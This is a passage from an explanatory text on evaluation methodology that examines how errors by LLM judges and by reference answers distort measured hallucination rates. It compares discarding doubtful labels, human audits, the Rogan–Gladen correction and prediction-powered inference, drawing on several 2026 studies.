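Some researchers try to avoid false rejections by removing doubtful labels before the test. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) did this for a learned detector that extracts features from the model's internal activations at each token and combines each feature's highest value into a score. GPT-5 mini first compared every answer with the reference answer. If it labelled an answer hallucinated, it judged the answer again without the reference. Fujikawa and Sato discarded the answer if the second verdict was "correct".

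They checked this procedure on 2,000 answers from TruthfulQA that already had human labels. It discarded 147, and the judge's labels agreed with the human ones on 95.3% of the remaining 1,853. The judge rejected 83 of 980 correct answers (8.5%) but accepted only 4 of 873 false ones (0.5%). The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incomplete. The 8.5% leaves out the discarded answers, so it is not the false-rejection rate of the first verdict, which was 20% if all 147 were correct.

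The 8.5% false-rejection rate cannot apply to every dataset. On TriviaQA, the procedure labelled only 7.6% of the remaining answers from Llama-3.3-70B as hallucinated, so the rate there cannot be higher than 7.6%. The new detector's measured AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.937. By the formula for unrelated errors, even a perfect detector could not reach 0.937 if more than about 13% of the answers labelled hallucinated were correct. So either the judge wrongly rejected at most about 1% of the correct answers, or its errors were related to the detector's score. They could be related because the same judge labelled the training data, and the detector could have learned which correct answers the judge tends to reject.

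The share of answers discarded ranged from about 3% on TriviaQA to between 18% and 25% on SQuAD. But the procedure discards only answers that the judge first labelled hallucinated, so it removes a much larger share of that group. The table gives the figures for Llama-3.3-70B's test answers, with the last three columns calculated from the published counts.

| Dataset | Test answers | First labelled hallucinated | Discarded | Share of those first labelled hallucinated (%) |
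|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5,500 | 544 | 138 | 25 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 3,000 | 1,155 | 371 | 32 |
| Natural Questions | 5,500 | 2,431 | 969 | 40 |
| SQuAD | 5,500 | 3,212 | 1,386 | 43 |

SQuAD's high rate is unsurprising, since the models answered its questions without the accompanying paragraphs. The rate rose with the answering model's size, perhaps because larger models more often give a correct answer that the dataset does not list.

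Discarding these answers removes many false rejections, but the remaining test set no longer represents the model's answers. If all 1,386 discarded SQuAD answers were correct, the test lacks 38% of the model's correct answers. The detector's AUROC on the remaining answers was 0.880. If it could not distinguish the discarded answers from false ones at all, its AUROC on the full set would be 0.74, even with every remaining label right. If it scored the discarded answers like other correct answers, its AUROC would stay the same.

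Some of the discarded answers are probably false. GPT-5 mini would accept a false answer in the second check if it made the same mistake as the answering model, and the answering model may be confident in mistakes that are widely shared. Many detectors rely on signs of uncertainty, so the procedure may remove the hallucinations that are hardest for them to detect.

Labels can still be wrong after the second check. It does not re-examine answers that matched a wrong reference answer, and it cannot fix the label on a correct answer if GPT-5 mini lacks the relevant fact. Such facts are often obscure, and the answering model may be uncertain about them too. If it is, a detector gets credit for flagging a correct answer.

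Fujikawa and Sato tested all the detectors on the same filtered answers, but the new detector and its main rival differ by only 0.8 to 1.5 points when averaged over the four datasets, depending on the answering model. Up to a quarter of the answers were filtered out of some of these tests, so differences this small may not hold for the full set.

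## How can label errors be found and corrected?

Discarding doubtful answers, as Fujikawa and Sato did, changes which answers the test covers. An evaluator can instead keep every answer, have people check a sample of the labels, and use the errors they find to repair the dataset or adjust the hallucination rate. How well this works depends on which labels people check and what information they have.

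### Auditing a sample of labels

Suppose a model with a true hallucination rate of 5% attempts 10,000 questions, and the labels have the invented error rates used earlier, α = 4.0% and β = 1.3%. The evaluator knows only the totals in the last row of this table.

| | Labelled incorrect | Labelled correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 494 | 6 | 500 |
| Correct answers | 384 | 9,116 | 9,500 |
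| Total | 878 | 9,122 | 10,000 |

To audit the labels, the evaluator first draws a random sample from every label class, say 200 answers labelled "incorrect" and 200 labelled "correct". If the model sometimes abstains, the evaluator also needs to sample the answers labelled "not attempted", because the judge may have mistaken some definite answers for abstentions, and those should count as attempts.

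The auditors see each question and answer, but not the reference answer or the label. They look up the fact, decide whether the answer is correct and write down their source. They need to agree beforehand on rules for near misses, such as how far off a number may be and whether a false extra detail counts. Once their verdict is final, they compare it with the label and look at the reference answer. If the label is wrong, they record a judge error when the reference answer is sound and a reference error when it is not.

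Auditors who judge by the reference answer cannot find errors in it. In the example, 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and the model gives the true answer to 95% of those questions. Auditors who accepted every reference answer would count these true answers as hallucinations and measure a hallucination rate of 5% + 0.03 × 95% ≈ 7.9%, however many answers they checked.

In a typical sample, the auditors would find about 87 correct answers among the 200 labelled "incorrect", and no wrong answers among the 200 labelled "correct". Dividing 87 by the 287 correct answers in the sample gives an α of 30%, which is far too high. The sample contains 23% of all answers labelled "incorrect" but only 2% of those labelled "correct", so the evaluator has to weight the two groups by their true sizes. If a is the share of correct answers among those labelled "incorrect", and b the share of wrong answers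 among those labelled "correct", then

h = m(1 − a) + (1 − m)b

α = ma / (1 − h)

β = (1 − m)b / h

With m = 8.78%, a = 43.5% and b = 0, the hallucination rate h is 5.0% and α is 4.0%, as they should be.

The audit provides much less information about β. It found no wrong answers among 200, but b could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. In that case, 137 of the 9,122 answers labelled "correct" would be false acceptances, h would rise to 6.3%, and β would rise to 22%. An evaluator who needs to know β must therefore check many more answers labelled "correct", even though nearly all of them will be right.

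### Checking only the failures

Many evaluators check only the answers labelled "incorrect", because there are fewer of them and they are more likely to contain errors. Wei and colleagues did this with the 56 mismatches in their check of SimpleQA. Such a check removes false rejections but leaves every false acceptance in place. If the auditors make no mistakes, the resulting rate is

m(1 − a) = h(1 − β)

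which is below the true rate whenever β is above zero.

The bias is negligible in the example, where the rate would be 4.9% instead of 5.0%, but it can be large with a lenient judge. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, human annotators labelled 44.6% of the answers as hallucinated. With the factual prompt, GPT-5-mini's β was 16.5%, so rechecking only the answers it rejected would give a rate of 37.2%. Llama-3-8B's β was 64.8%, so the same procedure would give 15.7%.

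One-sided checking especially favours a contaminated model. The invented model that had memorised the dataset's wrong answers had a measured failure rate of 1.9% under a judge that always accepts those answers. All of its recorded failures were correct answers, so rechecking them would lower the measured rate to zero, although the true rate is 3%.

A developer can also distort a comparison by rechecking its own model's failures and quoting other models' original rates. Even if the developer makes no mistakes, only its own model benefits from removing false rejections.

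### An audit of 5,068 labels

*LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked every label in its evaluation, so its audit covers both kinds of error. The paper presents a system, also called LazyMem, that picks out relevant messages from long conversations so that a language model can answer questions about them. It compares two versions of the system with eleven other methods on 100 questions from the memory test LongMemEval, and with ten of those methods on 314 questions from LoCoMo, another memory test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers against the reference answers. Three experts then checked all 5,068 labels and decided each one by majority vote.

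On LongMemEval, the experts found 18 false rejections and 16 false acceptances among 1,300 labels. On LoCoMo, they found 293 false rejections and one false acceptance among 3,768 labels. For example, the judge rejected "3" where the reference was "3 weddings", and did not recognize that "last week" referred to the right date.

The table shows six of the methods on LoCoMo. The values of α are calculated from the published scores and error counts.

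| Method | Judge's score (%) | False rejections | Score after correcting judge errors (%) | α (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LazyMem, 32B version | 69 | 18 | 75 | 8 |
| LazyMem, 4B version | 68 | 22 | 75 | 9 |
| Plain retrieval of 50 messages | 66 | 25 | 74 | 11 |
| Plain retrieval of 20 messages | 67 | 20 | 74 | 9 |
| NanoMemory | 68 | 13 | 72 | 6 |
| Mem0 | 45 | 35 | 56 | 20 |

The two versions of LazyMem still led all the methods that did not receive the relevant passages in advance. NanoMemory, which had tied for second place, fell behind both forms of plain retrieval because the judge had wrongly rejected fewer of its answers than of theirs.

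The experts also found 19 LoCoMo questions with wrong reference answers, such as the wrong date or person. Yu and colleagues kept these questions in both the original and the corrected scores, and excluded them only when analysing why the systems had failed. LazyMem's corrected lead over plain retrieval is about one percentage point, or roughly three questions, so correcting the 19 reference answers could reverse it. The 32B version has a much safer lead on LongMemEval, where it scored 93% and the best competitor scored 83%.

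The experts saw the reference answer and the judge's verdict during the audit, which may have made them less likely to question an answer that both supported. But they could also read the complete conversations, which let them recognise the 19 faulty references. Auditors of general knowledge questions have no single record that establishes the correct answer, so it is more important to hide the reference answer from them.

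### Finding wrong reference answers

A random audit is an inefficient way to repair a dataset. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, checking 200 questions will uncover about six errors. To find more, an evaluator can run several strong models on the dataset's questions and have people inspect those where the models' answers differ from the reference answer. The most suspicious questions are those where the models' answers also match one another.

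Agreement among models does not prove that the reference answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes, so a person still has to check a source. The method also misses a wrong reference answer when the models give that same answer.

Searching the web, as Haas and colleagues did for SimpleQA, reduces reliance on what the models learned in training. But a search can return many pages that copied the same false statement, so their agreement adds little evidence. Both methods select suspicious questions, so the share of errors among the questions they flag is not an estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset.

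### Audit, then score

Evaluators can check and correct labels whenever they test a new model. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure called "audit, then score" for checking claims in long research reports written by AI agents. The benchmark stores a label for each claim and the reasons for it. If a tested model's verdict differs from the label, the model must submit its verdict with evidence. An auditor compares this evidence with the stored reasons and changes the label if the model's case is stronger. The evaluator scores the model only after these changes.

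Huang and colleagues developed the procedure because experts who worked alone made many mistakes. They recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge who had published research in the field of the reports they checked. Among the claims, the researchers hid some with known answers, most of which they had made by inserting an error into a real sentence. The experts labelled only 60.8% of these test claims correctly when working alone. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they had audited the verdicts of three increasingly capable agents.

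The experts' score of 60.8% mainly reflects how often they overlooked errors, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set contained a deliberate error. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, so the figure does not estimate how often experts are right about ordinary claims. Claims from research reports are also much harder to check than a name or a date, so auditors of short factual answers should do better.

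The table shows what happened to the hidden claims when the experts audited the first agent.

| Expert at first | Agent | Expert after the audit | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8 |

When the expert was wrong, they changed to the right label four times out of five if the agent was right, but never if the agent was also wrong. The improvement therefore does not seem to come from a second look alone. The result also means that this procedure cannot find an error that the expert and the agent share, just as comparing several models cannot find an error they all share, though a more capable agent may expose it in a later round.

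The first round of labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audits took the rest. The number of claims that needed an expert fell from 621 to 361, then to 247 and finally to 182. Final accuracy would have been 76.2% if the experts had audited only a random quarter of the disagreements in each round, and 89.5% if they had audited three quarters.

Repeated revisions can favour the models that propose them, because those models' evidence determines which labels change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan a new expert audit whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels. Their own agent scored highest on the finished benchmark, but it had proposed changes in two of the three audit rounds, so its lead over other systems may be overstated.

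They also tested the agent on two older fact-checking datasets and examined the cases in which it disagreed with the labels. This review raised the agent's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact and by 11 points, to 93.0%, on Factcheck-Bench. The higher figures may overstate its accuracy because the review left out cases in which the agent and the dataset made the same mistake.

### Correcting the measured rate

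An evaluator who knows α and β can correct a hallucination rate without identifying the wrong labels, by solving the earlier equation m = α + (1 − α − β)h for the true rate h. Subtracting α from both sides and dividing by 1 − α − β gives

h = (m − α) / (1 − α − β)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With m = 8.8%, α = 4.0% and β = 1.3%,

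h = (0.088 − 0.040) / (1 − 0.040 − 0.013) = 0.048 / 0.947 = 5.1%

The true rate is 5.0%, and the difference comes from rounding.

In practice, α is itself an estimate. If the auditors check 200 correct answers and find that the judge rejected 4% of them, the 95% margin of error for α is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) = 2.7 percentage points

The corrected rate has nearly the same uncertainty and could lie anywhere from about 2.4% to 7.8%, even if m and β were known exactly.

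Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes all three sources of uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − h)²α(1 − α)/n_c + h²β(1 − β)/n_w] / (1 − α − β)²

where n is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and n_c and n_w are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the audit. For small audits, they adjust the estimates slightly by adding an imaginary success and failure to each. They simulated a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. With 1,000 test answers and 200 audited ones, their 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval based on the uncorrected labels almost never did, except at a few levels of accuracy where the judge's errors happened to cancel.

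For a model that seldom hallucinates, the term with α dominates, so the audit should consist mostly of correct answers. Lee and colleagues derive an allocation rule under which about 190 of the 200 audited answers in the example should be correct and 10 wrong. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which answers are correct, but can approximate this mix by sampling mainly from those labelled "correct", provided that the later calculation weights the groups.

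The corrected estimate may be no more precise than one from the auditors' verdicts alone. To find 200 correct answers in a random sample, the auditors have to check about 210, and those 210 verdicts give the hallucination rate with a margin of ±2.9 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise, assuming unlimited judge labels. If α and β are both 5%, it is more precise only for true hallucination rates between about 6% and 94%, and if both are above about 15%, it never is.

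They also measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Factual questions with reference answers are usually easier to judge than preferences, but good models hallucinate so rarely that the correction may still gain little.

### Prediction-powered inference

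Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same audit. The auditors check a random sample drawn from all the answers, and their verdicts provide the initial estimate. The evaluator then uses the judge's labels to adjust for a sample that happens to contain unusually many or few wrong answers:

estimated h = h_s + λ(m_r − m_s)

Here h_s is the auditors' hallucination rate for the sample, m_s is the judge's rate for the same sample, and m_r is the judge's rate for the remaining answers. The weight λ determines how strongly the judge's labels affect the result.

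Suppose the auditors find 12 wrong answers among 210, or 5.7%. The judge labelled 10.0% of those 210 answers "incorrect", but 8.8% of the rest, so the sample seems to contain too many wrong answers. With λ = 0.54, the estimate falls to 5.7 + 0.54 × (8.8 − 10.0) = 5.1%.

A judge that is too strict or too lenient does not bias this estimate, because its average error affects m_r and m_s equally and cancels out. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), this holds for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone. PPI++ is the version that chooses λ to minimise the variance.

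The next table compares the methods for a benchmark the size of SimpleQA, with 4,326 attempted answers, of which 210 are audited. The margins come from the formulas and the example's error rates.

| Method | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Auditors' verdicts alone | ±2.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.9 |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 |

PPI++ gives the narrowest interval because it uses both the judge's error rates and the number of wrong answers in the audit, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator uses only the error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Without a judge, an evaluator would need about 430 human verdicts to get the same margin of ±2.1 points, so the judge's labels roughly double the value of the audit. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this number of verdicts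 the effective sample size.

The margins are only approximate because the audit contains few wrong answers, about ten. For small samples, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* recommends intervals based on the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the estimate varies. It also describes versions of PPI that sample some answers, such as those on which the judge is uncertain, more often than others.

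Both PPI and Rogan–Gladen assume the auditors' verdicts are correct. If the auditors follow wrong reference answers, both methods will produce a narrow interval around the wrong rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of partial human audits, lists errors in human labels among the problems it does not fully model.

### Error rates from another model

Auditing one model and applying its α and β to others saves work, but it is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Those rates can vary: in Yu and colleagues' audit, α ranged from 6% to 20% across models with the same judge and the same questions.

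Correcting a judge's estimate with error rates measured on another model's answers can make the estimate less accurate. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini with the factual prompt put Mistral-7B's hallucination rate at 53.7%, close to the 51.0% found by human labeling. On Gemma-2-9B's answers, the same judge rejected about 6% of correct answers (α) and accepted just under 20% of hallucinated ones (β). Applying those rates to Mistral would raise its estimate to about 63%, because the judge rejected 22% of Mistral's correct answers rather than 6%.

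Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased when the audited answers come from another model with a different accuracy, even if α and β are the same for both models. Consider a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If the audited model is wrong 25% of the time and the tested model 50% of the time, PPI with λ = 1 estimates the tested model's hallucination rate as 40% instead of 50%. Rogan–Gladen would give the right rate, because it only needs the judge's error rates to be the same for both models.

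Fiedler compared the methods on the MMLU-Pro questions described earlier, where Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The methods marked "double" used twice as many human labels.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
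| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates, double | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate audits | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| PPI++, separate audits, double | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

With shared error rates, the correction moved both estimates further from the truth, and neither interval contained the true difference. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J = 1 − α − β, so a mistake in the error rates affects the estimate more as J shrinks. For Gemma's biology answers, J was 0.09, which multiplies the effect of such mistakes by about eleven. Measuring the rates separately removed the false confidence, but the biology interval was then too wide to be useful.

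PPI++ did better because it relies less on a poor judge. As J approaches zero, so does the best λ, and the estimate relies more on the auditors' verdicts. In biology, PPI++ found the right direction but still put the difference at about three times its true size. Fiedler notes that a mismatch between the audited answers and the rest can bias PPI++ without affecting the usual checks of judge quality, and advises caution about any estimate when J is this low.

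Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the evaluator should not use the same error rates for both models. Even an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify doing so. In mathematics, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, and correcting both models with shared error rates still turned a near tie into an apparent nine-point lead for Qwen.
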